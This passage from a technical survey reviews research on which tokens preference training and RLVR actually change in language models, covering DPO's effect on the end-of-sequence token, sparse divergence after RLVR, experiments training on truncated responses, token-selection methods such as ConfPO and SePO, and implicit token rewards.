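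Lin and colleagues took this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues had proposed in *LIMA* (2023) after tuning a model on only 1,000 examples. The hypothesis is that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and alignment mainly teaches it which format to use with users. To test this on behaviour as well, Lin and colleagues gave base models a prompt with instructions and three example answers in an assistant's style. With this prompt and no further training, strong base models matched or outperformed Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70B-Chat on a set of 1,000 instructions.

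That result shows how much of a 2023 assistant's behaviour a prompt could reproduce. The token counts are less informative about preference training, because only one of the three pairs of models that Lin and colleagues compared, Llama 2 and its chat version, involved RLHF. The chat version had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, and the counts combine the effects of both stages, so they don't show which tokens RLHF changed.

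The two models' predictions also became more similar over the course of a response. The KL divergence fell, and the base model's probability for the written token approached 1 towards the end. Part of this decline comes from the method, because by then the base model is continuing hundreds of words in the chat model's style.

### DPO and the token that ends a response

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, isolated the effect of preference training by comparing fine-tuned models before and after DPO. They trained a Mistral model and a Tulu 2 model, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They measured log-ratios on responses from the dataset and averaged them for each token in the vocabulary.

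Most tokens became less probable, in line with the displacement that Razin and colleagues found for whole responses. The changes were very uneven, and a small group of tokens were outliers. Among tokens that occurred at least 100 times, the end-of-sequence token, which a model writes to finish its response, fell most in probability. Lower values of $\beta$, which allow the model to move further from the reference model, made this token's probability fall more and generally led to longer responses. With the $\beta$ that gave the Mistral model its best score for following instructions, responses were 75% longer than before DPO.

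Averages over the vocabulary don't usually show where in a response a change occurred, except for the end-of-sequence token, which comes only at the end. Lowering its probability at a point where the response could stop makes the model more likely to add another sentence, so a change to this one token can have a large effect on length even if the wording before it stays the same.

Liu and colleagues point out that an average log-ratio of −10 makes a token about 22,000 times less probable, and that a limit on the KL divergence of whole responses doesn't prevent this. The formula for KL divergence shows why. Suppose the reference model gives a token probability $q$, and the trained model stops using it and divides its probability among the other tokens in proportion. The KL divergence at that position is then

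$$\log\frac{1}{1-q}$$

The KL divergence is 0.69 for $q = 0.5$ and 0.01 for $q = 0.01$. It is about the same whether the token becomes a thousand or a million times less probable, because it weights each log-ratio by the trained model's own probabilities, so a token that the model has stopped writing adds very little.

DPO protects against this even less, since its loss contains no KL term. Both responses in a pair normally end with the end-of-sequence token. If that token's log-probability falls by 10 in each, the drops cancel and the loss doesn't change.

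The reference model still helped. When Liu and colleagues removed it from the loss, the best resulting model scored lower than the best DPO model and wrote responses more than twice as long. Lowering $\beta$ too far also hurt performance. At 0.005, the Mistral model scored worse than at 0.1, and the Tulu 2 model's output degenerated.

### Where RLVR changes a model

The most detailed measurements come from experiments with RLVR, which also scores whole responses but is not preference training. The reward in these experiments does not favour polite or well-organised responses.

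*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RLVR. One used SimpleRL, a recipe based on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. The other used DAPO, which drops the KL penalty and lets the probability of a rare token grow more in each round of updates. The study sampled 32 solutions to each problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and measured the JS divergence from the base model along these solutions.

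The model trained with DAPO had near-zero divergence from the base model at more than 83% of positions, even though DAPO had no penalty for moving away from it. Under SimpleRL, the share was more than 98%. Meng and colleagues found similarly sparse changes in two smaller Qwen models and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, and on science questions.

These figures depend partly on how the researchers prepared the distributions. By default, they kept only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of 0.7, because the system sampled from the same reduced set. If training raises a token's probability from 0.71 to 0.99, that token is the only one in the reduced set both before and after training, so the measured divergence is zero, whereas the full distributions would give 0.09. When the researchers repeated the measurement on estimates of the full distributions, the great majority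 of positions still had near-zero divergence.

On average, the divergence was highest near the beginning of a solution, fell in the middle and rose slightly towards the end. The researchers link the early changes to the choice of approach, and the late ones to the format of the answer and the decision to stop. In individual solutions, though, large changes also occurred at scattered points.

Numerals and operators rarely changed. The tokens at high-divergence positions included common function words, terms used in reasoning and fragments of equations. The word alone did not reliably predict divergence, since "the" was among the most frequent tokens at these positions but had a low divergence in most of its occurrences. Divergence probably depends on whether the choice of token determines which approach the solution takes. "The" can begin a sentence about a new approach, or it can come before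 a noun that the preceding text already determines.

SimpleRL mostly changed tokens at positions where the base model had been uncertain. DAPO changed tokens at those positions too, and at some where the base model had been confident.

At positions with a JS divergence above 0.1, the trained model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top-ranked tokens at these positions had a base probability below 0.01. Training seldom made low-probability tokens top-ranked, even though they can dominate the gradient.

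At around 30% of these positions, the two models ranked the same token first. Lin and colleagues' method would count such positions as unshifted if the model generated that token, despite the large change in probability.

### Swapping tokens between the two models

To find out whether the changed positions account for the gain in accuracy, Meng and colleagues let one model write a solution and the other intervene. At each step, the intervening model chose the token if the JS divergence between the two models exceeded a threshold, which was between 0.03 and 0.1 in these runs. Otherwise the main model chose it. They also limited the number of interventions, and once the limit was reached, the main model finished the solution alone.

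The table shows how many token replacements it took to bring the base model up to about the trained model's accuracy, or the trained model down to about the base model's. It leaves out replacements where both models chose the same token.

| Competition and training | Replacement | Tokens per solution | Share of tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Trained tokens in base text | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% → above 25% |
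| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Base tokens in trained text | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% → below 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Trained tokens in base text | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% → above 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Base tokens in trained text | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% → below 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Trained tokens in base text | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% → above 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Base tokens in trained text | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% → below 4% |
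| AIME 2025, DAPO | Trained tokens in base text | 230 | 6.5% | 5.0% → above 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Base tokens in trained text | 181 | 9.9% | 32.0% → below 4.5% |

So the base model can write more than 90% of a solution and still reach the trained model's accuracy. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of replacements, so the gain doesn't come from one decisive token. Even the first few replacements had a measurable effect.

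Most of the base model's replacements looked reasonable, and a human reader might have treated some as interchangeable with the originals, but they led to worse solutions. A token can therefore be a deciding token without looking important, so it is risky to judge from a list of words which changes are only stylistic.

Swapping models has no effect where their distributions are identical, so the gain could only be transferred at positions where they differ. It is more informative that so few replacements were enough to recover accuracy in these tests, because the small differences left uncorrected elsewhere could have mattered together. The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at its positions, so a divergence of 0.03 at each of 900 positions adds up to 27, which is enough in principle for the two models to write very different solutions.

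The experiment doesn't identify which of the replaced tokens mattered. Some of the 280 tokens in the DAPO test may have been incidental changes. No one could have listed the replacements in advance, because the trained model had to evaluate every position to find them.

Meng and colleagues also tried using divergence to weight tokens during training. In one run they gave more weight to tokens whose probabilities had recently changed a lot, and in another to tokens whose probabilities had changed little. Average accuracy on three sets of competition problems was 42.5% with ordinary DAPO, 45.1% with more weight on large changes and 44.9% with more weight on small ones. Because the opposite weightings helped about equally, the experiment doesn't favour either group of tokens, although Meng and colleagues read it as support for the idea that a few targeted tokens drive the improvement.

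### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning does not always change only a few token positions. When Meng and colleagues trained the same base model to imitate 42,000 solutions from a DeepSeek-R1 dataset, many more positions changed, throughout the response. The imitation-trained model also more often favored tokens that had low probability under the base model.

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, found a similar contrast using Lin and colleagues' categories. They trained models with either SFT or GRPO on reasoning problems derived from programming contests. The table compares their figures with the earlier ones for Llama 2.

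| Comparison | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and its chat version (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Before and after SFT (Zhang and colleagues) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Before and after GRPO (Zhang and colleagues) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

After GRPO, about one token in 500 was outside the starting model's top three predictions, compared with one in 18 after SFT. SFT shifted many words used to describe tasks, such as "requested" and "allowed", while GRPO shifted only a few words, including "count", "sum" and "determined". Zhang and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches the model much of the training data's phrasing, and that GRPO makes narrower changes to the reasoning.

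The starting models had already been through instruction tuning or training on another model's reasoning, so GRPO had less to change than it would in a base model. GRPO and SFT also differed in amount of training and learning rate. Still, GRPO improved Qwen3-8B more while shifting fewer tokens. It raised the model's average on general reasoning tests from 60.2% to 63.8%, whereas SFT raised it to 61.7%.

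Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone can produce shares much like those for Llama 2's chat version. This supports the suspicion that much of what Lin and colleagues measured came from SFT rather than RLHF, but only weakly, because the models and tasks are so different.

A likely reason for the contrast is that GRPO trains the model on its own responses, in which most tokens are already probable, while SFT usually pushes it towards another writer's phrasing at every position. If this is right, RLHF should resemble GRPO, and DPO on responses from other models should change more of the wording. None of these comparisons tests that prediction.

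Reinforcement learning can also produce broad changes. *Rebellious Student* (2026) applied Meng and colleagues' measure to GRPO and to RLRT, a variant of RLVR designed to encourage exploration. GRPO stayed close to the base model at most positions, but RLRT had far more positions with a JS divergence above 0.1. At those positions, the most likely token after RLRT was one with a base probability below 0.001 more than ten times as often as after GRPO. Sparsity therefore depends on the training method, and using a single score for the whole response doesn't guarantee it.

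### Words such as "wait"

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, took solutions by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and checked where smaller models from the same family would have chosen a different token. The choices differed most often at words such as "wait", "perhaps", "maybe" and "alternatively".

These words cluster at the start of sentences. The rate of disagreement with an ordinary model was about 40% at the first tokens of a sentence and fell to about 15% within a few more. Over the whole response, the rate dropped early to about 20%, then rose and stayed near 30%, whereas for Llama 2 it had faded. Li and colleagues infer that reasoning ability is less superficial than instruction following, because a longer context doesn't bring the ordinary model into agreement.

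The comparison has two weaknesses. The smaller models had only 1.5 billion parameters, so some of the disagreement could be due to size, but not all of it, because a reasoning model of the same small size disagreed much less. The large model had also learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output, so the study shows the effect of copying a model trained by reinforcement learning, not the direct effect of rewarding whole responses.

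Li and colleagues then tested the sentence openings by letting the large model begin sentences and a small one finish them. On four sets of mathematics and science problems, this kept 86% to 100% of the large model's performance and cut the estimated computation by 30% to 50%. However, the large model supplied more than a "wait", because after its first few tokens it continued until the two models' top choices had matched several times in a row.

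### Do few changed positions mean that little was learned?

In one sense, these results support the superficial alignment hypothesis. The base models could continue a good answer once it had begun, and RLVR mostly chose among tokens that the base model already found plausible. The models trained with SimpleRL or GRPO show little sign of learning in the sense of acquiring facts or words that the base model lacked.

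But the number of changed positions is a poor measure of how much behaviour changed. Suppose a solution requires ten correct choices, and the base model makes each one with probability 0.6. With sampling, all ten are correct 0.6% of the time. Training that raises each probability to 0.9 increases this to 35%. Neither counting method would detect a change at any position, because the JS divergence at each choice is only 0.06, below the usual threshold, and the correct token was already the base model's first choice.

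The base model in this example already had the ability to solve the problem, since always picking its most probable token would have solved it every time. That is consistent with the hypothesis, but the same explanation doesn't fit the AIME results. On AIME, the trained model often preferred a different token from the base model, and the base model could not identify where to depart from its own first choice. Learning where to do so raised accuracy from 8% to 45% with DAPO.

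Changed words that seem stylistic may still affect the rest of the answer. A "Thank you" at the start may change only the tone, but a "wait" in the middle of a solution can lead the model to recheck a step and find a mistake, or it can merely add length. Only an experiment that removes or replaces the word can show how it affects what the model writes next.

The evidence on preference training itself is weaker. Lin and colleagues' counts combine the effects of RLHF and supervised fine-tuning, and Liu and colleagues' averages show which tokens DPO changed but mostly not at which positions. Preferences also cover tone, length and organisation, which depend on many more words than the correctness of a final number does. A model trained on preferences could therefore change at more positions than Meng and colleagues' models did, even if a few of those positions still had most of the effect on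 any one quality.

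## Can a model learn the preference from part of the response?

Comparing a trained model with its reference model shows where the two differ, but not which parts of the training responses caused the difference. To find those parts, researchers have left some tokens out of training and checked whether the model still learns the preference. Some cut off the end of every response, while others keep the whole response as context but count only selected tokens in the loss.

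### Training on the beginning of each response

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Xuan Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut both the chosen and the rejected responses in three public preference datasets (Skywork, UltraFeedback and RLHFlow) to their first 50, 40, 33 or 25%, and left the preference labels unchanged. Xuan Qi is a different researcher from Xiangyu Qi, who led the work on refusals.

They trained a reward model on each version, starting from the small model Gemma-2b-it. They tested each one on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferences that covers ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. The table gives each reward model's overall accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. The last row comes from a later repeat of the experiment on SHP, a dataset of human-written responses.

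| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85% | 75.88% | 76.35% | 70.00% | 69.92% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91% | 73.27% | 71.94% | 70.18% | 63.55% |
| RLHFlow | 65.96% | 72.16% | 69.71% | 62.44% | 55.62% |
| SHP (human-written) | 70.08% | 70.56% | 69.89% | 68.82% | 67.12% |

Training on half of each response was enough to match or nearly match the accuracy from full responses on all four datasets, though accuracy with UltraFeedback fell with every cut. Overall accuracy with Skywork stayed steady, but when the researchers kept 40% of each response, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4% and accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. The gain with RLHFlow also came from reasoning, which rose from 59.8% to 83.7% at the 50% cut, while the other categories changed by less than three points.

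The totals are not plain averages of the four categories. A plain average would fall from 75.9% to 75.2% for Skywork at the 40% cut, and rise from 71.1% to 72.6% for UltraFeedback at the 50% cut. Differences of about a percentage point in the table therefore mean little.

Qi, Qiu and colleagues also trained separate reward models on UltraFeedback's ratings for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Their average accuracy was 88% with full responses, 87% with the first 40% of each response and 70.5% with the first 10%.

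For DPO, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Skywork data and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares its answers with a baseline's. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers, was 21.45% before training. It rose to 24.90% after training on full responses, 25.19% with the first half of each response, and 24.85% with the first 40%. With the first quarter it was 21.13%, no better than before training. The test has 805 questions, so a win rate near 25% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The half-length responses were not meaningfully better than the full ones, and even the gain from full responses is modest.

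The repeat on SHP tested whether the pattern arises only because models had written the other responses. It doesn't seem to, since the reward model scored only three points lower when trained on just the first quarter of each human-written response. But Qi, Qiu and colleagues didn't report win rates for responses written by DPO models trained on SHP, so the repeat is evidence only about judging responses.

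In the published version, Qi, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that DPO may be bad at learning from later tokens. That could explain why the second half added nothing to the win rate, but it can't explain the reward models' results, which don't involve DPO.

### Switching models partway through

They also compared a Llama 3 model before and after several rounds of DPO. On 1,000 instructions, the KL divergence between the two versions was highest at the start of the response, where it peaked at about 0.35, and fell over the next 500 tokens.

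To test how much the early tokens mattered, they let the DPO model write the first $t$ tokens and the reference model write the rest. A separate reward model scored the results. For comparison, they blended the two models at every position:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(v) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(v)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)}\right)^{a}$$

Setting $a$ to 0 gives the reference model and setting it to 1 gives the DPO model. At a given total KL divergence from the reference model, the responses that switched partway generally received more reward than the blended ones. Early changes therefore produced more reward per unit of divergence than changes spread over the whole response.

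This doesn't show that the later changes were useless, which would require a response with an early switch to score as well as one the DPO model wrote in full. In another test, the DPO model wrote only the tokens, anywhere in the response, where its KL divergence from the reference model exceeded a threshold. This also beat the blend, so the advantage may come from using the DPO model where it differs most from the reference model, which is often but not always near the start.

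### Shorter responses or equal lengths?

Cutting responses also changes how much their lengths differ, which can itself affect DPO. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback with DPO and with SimPO, a variant that drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token instead of the sum. In some runs they cut each response to a share of its length. In others they first cut the longer response to the length of the shorter one, then kept a share of both. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

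| Training | 25% kept | 50% kept | 75% kept | 100% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, original lengths | 14.1% | 17.2% | 16.2% | 12.9% |
| DPO, equal lengths | 23.5% | 24.9% | 26.7% | 24.7% |
| SimPO, original lengths | 12.5% | 17.0% | 11.9% | 20.0% |
| SimPO, equal lengths | 19.9% | 26.1% | 24.5% | 24.2% |

Making the two responses equal in length helped DPO far more than shortening both in proportion. Proportional cuts, the kind that Qi, Qiu and colleagues made, lowered SimPO's score every time. So the finding that half a response is enough depends on the loss function as well as the data.

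Xiao and colleagues also tried SamPO, an earlier method that counts only a random subset of tokens to remove DPO's length bias. It raised the win rate from 12.9% to 22.4%, which is most of the improvement that equal lengths gave. Much of the benefit of cutting responses may therefore not depend on which tokens remain.

Xiao and colleagues found better evidence that early tokens matter in a test that didn't involve training on shortened responses. They cut 1,000 pairs of UltraFeedback responses at various positions, had a model complete each beginning several ways, and scored the completions with a reward model. Even short beginnings of chosen responses led to higher-scoring completions than those of rejected responses. The gap widened as the beginnings got longer, but by less and less. The scores estimate the expected quality of a response given its beginning, which is similar to the expected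 harm used in Young's theory.

*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) proposes a DPO loss that gives later tokens less weight, on the grounds that the model already predicts them well. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, this kind of weighting raised DPO's win rate from 12.9% to 15.1% but lowered SimPO's from 20.0% to 12.5%.

### What a successful cut leaves open

Even if a model learns as well from the first half of a response as from the whole, the second half may contain just as much information as the first. Suppose that each half, read alone, points to the preferred response 75% of the time, and that the errors in the two halves are independent. Someone who reads both and tosses a coin when they disagree is also right 75% of the time, so cutting either half doesn't reduce accuracy. The second half still helps show how reliable a judgment is, because the judgment is right 90% of the time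 when the two halves agree.

None of these studies made the natural comparison, which is to train a model on the endings alone. A fair test would keep the first half as context and count only the later tokens in the loss, since an ending may make no sense without its beginning. If endings worked as well as beginnings, a model could learn the preference from any part of the response. Much worse results from endings would strengthen the case that the signal is concentrated early in the response.

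Training on shortened responses also doesn't show what training on full responses changes. The loss for a full response includes its later tokens, and their gradients change the parameters whether or not the model could have learned the same preference without them. A model trained only on beginnings still writes complete answers, and its endings can change too because the parameters are shared. If training on shortened responses succeeds, it shows that the beginning is enough for a particular test, but a win rate or an accuracy score may miss what the model would have learned from the ending. Qi, Qiu and colleagues warn that training on shortened data may improve such metrics while moving the model further from what people actually value.

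It also matters where in the response the answer appears. In Qi, Qiu and colleagues' example, which asks whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger, both responses state their answer in the first few words and then explain it, so the beginning of each response contains its answer. In the earlier pens example, the number comes last. The first halves of "Three packs of four pens make 12" and "Three packs of four pens make 14" are identical, so if the model is trained only on those halves, every gradient term cancels and it learns nothing. If the two solutions had different working, the model would still learn something from the shortened pair, but perhaps only a preference for one style of working.

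Xiao and colleagues say their method may fail on mathematical reasoning, though they note that people rarely use DPO and similar methods for such tasks. They also found that the method depends on the preferred response still ranking higher after the responses are shortened. They checked this by completing the shortened responses and comparing the scores before and after. With SimPO on a dataset where 93.8% of pairs kept their ranking, cutting responses to equal lengths lowered the win rate by 2.8 points. On two datasets where more than 98% of pairs did, the win rate rose by 2.0 and 2.9 points.

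### Why random removal is a useful comparison

A test that removes only the tokens of interest can easily mislead, because removing any tokens does some damage. For example, in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) deleted very common tokens, such as "the", "and" and commas, from pairs of responses that people had compared. They then used an existing reward model to judge which response was better.

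| Text that the reward model read | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Full responses | 67.8% |
| Common tokens deleted | 61.4% |
| As many random tokens deleted | 56.7% |
| Only the common tokens | 51.7% |

Deleting the common tokens lowered the score by 6.4 points, while deleting the same number of random tokens lowered it by 11.1 points. The common tokens therefore mattered less than average for identifying the preferred response. Some of the loss in both cases probably came from the broken sentences that deletion creates.

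Leaving out random tokens is a useful comparison only if it removes a similar share of the text. Saini and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO while leaving about 50 common token types out of the loss but keeping them in the context. The win rate was 53.1%, compared with 50.4% for ordinary DPO and 50.2% when they left out 50 random types. But the 50 common types make up 36% of the tokens in similar responses, while 50 types picked at random from a vocabulary of over 100,000 would usually cover very little text. The random run was therefore probably close to ordinary DPO, and its score is weak evidence about whether it matters which tokens the loss omits. The result also depended heavily on the number of common types left out. Leaving out about 25 gave 48.2% and leaving out about 100 gave 42.7%, both worse than ordinary DPO.

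### ConfPO: training on the less predictable tokens

Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, ran a control that matches the number of tokens. Their method modifies SimPO so that the loss counts only tokens the model finds relatively hard to predict. A token counts if

$$\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})$$

A token counts only if its probability is no higher than the average for its response. The selection depends on the model's current probabilities, so it changes during training. About 40% of tokens counted at the start, and 45 to 49% by the end.

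In the control, the researchers selected the same share of tokens at random. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | All tokens (SimPO) | Random tokens | Less predictable tokens (ConfPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.1% | 23.3% | 28.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.0% | 24.0% | 28.3% |

In the random runs, dropping the same share of tokens lowered the score by three to four points. This makes it unlikely that more than half of the tokens are dispensable whichever ones they are, or that training on fewer tokens simply prevents overfitting. The gain over SimPO is much less certain, because it was between 0.3 and 2.1 points across four models, and Yoon and colleagues report standard deviations of about 1.6 points for the raw win rates. Llama-3-8B's raw win rate rose more, from 25.7% to 32.7%, but its answers also became about 50% longer.

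Random selection matches ConfPO in the number of tokens but not in the size of the gradient, so even this comparison can't show that unpredictable tokens reveal more about the preference. A token's logit gradient grows with $1-\pi$, so the less predictable tokens already supply most of the gradient. Suppose 40% of the tokens have an average probability of 0.3 and the rest have an average of 0.95. By the softmax formula, the 40% supply about 90% of the total logit gradient, whereas a random 40% would supply about 40%. ConfPO also averages over only the selected tokens, which more than doubles the average gradient in this example.

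In another run, Yoon and colleagues trained only on the more predictable tokens. The model learned to separate chosen from rejected responses on those tokens nearly as well as the other runs did on theirs, but its win rate did not improve and sometimes fell. A growing margin between chosen and rejected responses therefore doesn't guarantee better answers, even when the loss is computed on more than half of the text.

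The tokens that ConfPO selects are spread almost evenly through each response, so it also trains on the later parts, which Qi, Qiu and colleagues cut off. Both methods did about as well as training on every token. The models and datasets differ, but the simplest explanation is that responses repeat the information about the preference in several places. An experiment could check this by restricting ConfPO to the first or second half of each response.

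### SePO: choosing tokens with a smaller model

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, choose tokens by how much preference training changed them in another model. Their method, SePO, has three steps:

1. Train a small "oracle" model with DPO on preference data.
2. Compute each token's log-ratio between the oracle and its reference model. Keep the 30% of tokens with the highest log-ratios in each chosen response, and the 30% with the lowest in each rejected one.
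3. Train a larger model on the selected tokens only, with a loss similar to SimPO's.

Reading these log-ratios as credit for single tokens raises problems, but SePO uses them only to rank the tokens within a response. With a 1.1-billion-parameter oracle, SePO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-2-Chat-13B on AlpacaEval 2 from 8.4% to 17.5%, compared with 13.7% for DPO on all tokens and 16.4% for SimPO. For the 7-billion-parameter version, SePO reached 14.4%, DPO 7.8% and SimPO 13.6%.

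Yang, Liu and colleagues also varied the share of tokens kept in the loss. The smaller Llama model's win rate rose from 8.4% with a tenth of the tokens to 14.8% with half of them, then stayed near 14.7% as the share approached 90%. Keeping nearly all the tokens worked as well as keeping half, so it's doubtful that discarding the rest improved the model. The results suggest only that the lower-ranked half added little once the higher-ranked half was in the loss. As with the two halves of a response, the lower-ranked tokens might still have taught the model something by themselves.

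Yang, Liu and colleagues showed that training on badly selected tokens can be harmful. When they trained SePO's oracle on less than 40% of the preference data, a 1.1-billion-parameter chat model trained on its selections ended up worse than before training. The larger models needed even better oracles. The researchers didn't compare SePO with a random selection of tokens, and these results can't replace that comparison because a poor oracle may systematically favour the wrong tokens.

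On MT-Bench, a set of questions in several subjects, SePO scored best in 70% of the comparisons on general assistance and question answering, but in only 40% of those on mathematics and code. Yang, Liu and colleagues suggest that training on scattered tokens breaks up the logic of a solution. Their results can't confirm this, because SePO differs from the other methods in more than the share of tokens it uses. Repeating the sweep over token shares and scoring the models on mathematics problems would show whether learning to solve them requires training on a larger share of tokens than learning conversation does.

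## Can credit for a preference be assigned to single tokens?

SePO ranks tokens by their log-ratios after DPO, on the assumption that preference training changes the important tokens most. A token's implicit reward is its log-ratio multiplied by $\beta$. Summing these rewards over each response gives the two totals in the DPO margin, so they fully divide each response's credit among its tokens. But many other divisions have the same total, and different methods for finding the important tokens pick out different ones.

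### Writing as a series of decisions

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, gave the implicit token reward a theoretical basis. They treat writing as a series of decisions in which each token $y_t$, chosen after the text $s_t$, earns a reward $r_t$ that may be zero. They assume that a labeler's preference depends on the total rewards of the two responses:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r_{w,t} - \sum_t r_{l,t}\Big)$$

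Let $V(s)$ be the most that a model can still expect to earn from the unfinished text $s$, after paying the KL penalty. The best possible policy $\pi^*$ then satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The implicit token reward on the left therefore combines the token's own reward with how much the token raises or lowers the expected reward from the rest of the response. A good first step in a solution can have a positive implicit reward even if only the final answer receives a reward.

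In the sum of a whole response's implicit rewards, each $V$ between the beginning and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. $V$ is zero at the end, so the sum is the total reward minus $V(x)$, the value of the prompt. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $V(x)$ cancels when they are compared, and the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes the DPO margin. Fitting preferences between whole responses is therefore equivalent to fitting a set of token rewards.

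The equation holds for the best policy, but a real model has been trained with a limited number of updates on a limited set of pairs. Rafailov and colleagues note that the training data determine how close the learned credit comes to the true rewards.

### (0, 0, 2) or (1, 1, 0)?

Suppose a three-token response has a total reward of 2. Its tokens could have earned (0, 0, 2), which gives the last token all the credit, or (1, 1, 0), which gives it none. A labeler who compares whole responses would prefer the same responses in either case.

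Reward shaping turns one division into the other. It adds to each token's reward the change in some function $\Phi$ of the text so far:

$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

If $\Phi$ is 0 at the start, 1 after the first token, 2 after the second and 0 at the end, the token rewards (0, 0, 2) become (1, 1, 0). The same $\Phi$ applies to other responses with the same beginning, so a different third token that used to earn 0 now earns −2, which keeps that response's total at 0. Ng and colleagues (1999) proved that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, and Rafailov and colleagues show that it leaves the preferences unchanged too. For any two sets of token rewards that give every response the same total, some $\Phi$ converts one into the other, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given unfinished text.

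DPO's best policy does single out one of these sets, because the probabilities at each position have to sum to one. Suppose that $\beta$ is 1, that the reference model chooses between two equally likely tokens at each of the three positions, and that the total reward is 2 if the third token is right and 0 if it is wrong, whatever the first two are. Before the third choice, $V$ is $\log(0.5e^2 + 0.5)$, or 1.43, and the first two tokens don't change it. The implicit rewards of the right response are therefore (0, 0, 0.57), whether we write its true rewards as (0, 0, 2) or as (1, 1, 0). They add up to 0.57 instead of 2 because they leave out $V(x)$, which is also 1.43.

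For large $\beta$, $V$ approaches the average reward of the reference model's continuations, so a token's implicit reward approaches the change that the token makes to the expected reward. This is Young's change in expected harm with the sign reversed.

But the response would also total 2 if the first two choices added 1 each to the reward and the third added nothing. Its implicit rewards would then be (0.38, 0.38, 0). The two cases differ only in the rewards of other responses: changing the first token leaves the reward unchanged in the first case and lowers it by 1 in the second. A dataset can distinguish the cases only if it has enough different responses to the same prompt. If it has a single pair, with three right choices in the chosen response and three wrong ones in the rejected response, the difference in reward is 2 in both cases, so the DPO loss is the same however the credit is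 split. The split that training reaches depends on the token gradients, which depend on how predictable each token was.

Even with perfect data, the implicit reward doesn't measure how much a labeler cared about a token. A probability can't exceed 1, so the implicit reward can't exceed $\beta \log(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, this limit is 0.069 for a token that the reference model gave a probability of 0.5, and 0.001 for a token it gave 0.99. If the reference model was already nearly certain of the right answer, that answer gets almost no credit.

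A negative implicit reward doesn't necessarily mark a bad token either. The average implicit reward over tokens sampled from the reference model at a position is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is negative wherever the two models differ. If training moves the probabilities of two tokens from 0.50 each to 0.90 and 0.10, their log-ratios are +0.59 and −1.61, which average −0.51. Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why chosen responses often become less probable under DPO. Developers commonly train the reference model to imitate the chosen responses first, so those responses resemble its samples, and their average log-ratio has to fall.

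### What the implicit rewards pick out

Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then tested whether its implicit rewards could be used to locate mistakes. In a correct summary of a post asking whether to negotiate a 38k job offer, they changed the offer to 250k and the entry-level position to a management one. The implicit rewards changed mainly at the tokens for the false salary and position, although nobody had marked errors in the training data. Rafailov and colleagues call this evidence qualitative. It consists of a few examples with conspicuous errors that they inserted themselves.

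They also searched for summaries with a high probability under the DPO model, which in their theory amounts to searching for a high reward. Keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step raised the win rate by 10 to 15%. Keeping more than five lowered it again and made the summaries much longer, so the summary with the highest learned reward isn't the best one.

Other examples are less clear. Christopoulou and colleagues used DPO to train GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. Words such as "pretty" (in "pretty good") and "weak" had high implicit rewards, but so did various isolated tokens, and the researchers call the pattern inconsistent. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) cites a finding that punctuation and line breaks can get disproportionately large implicit rewards.

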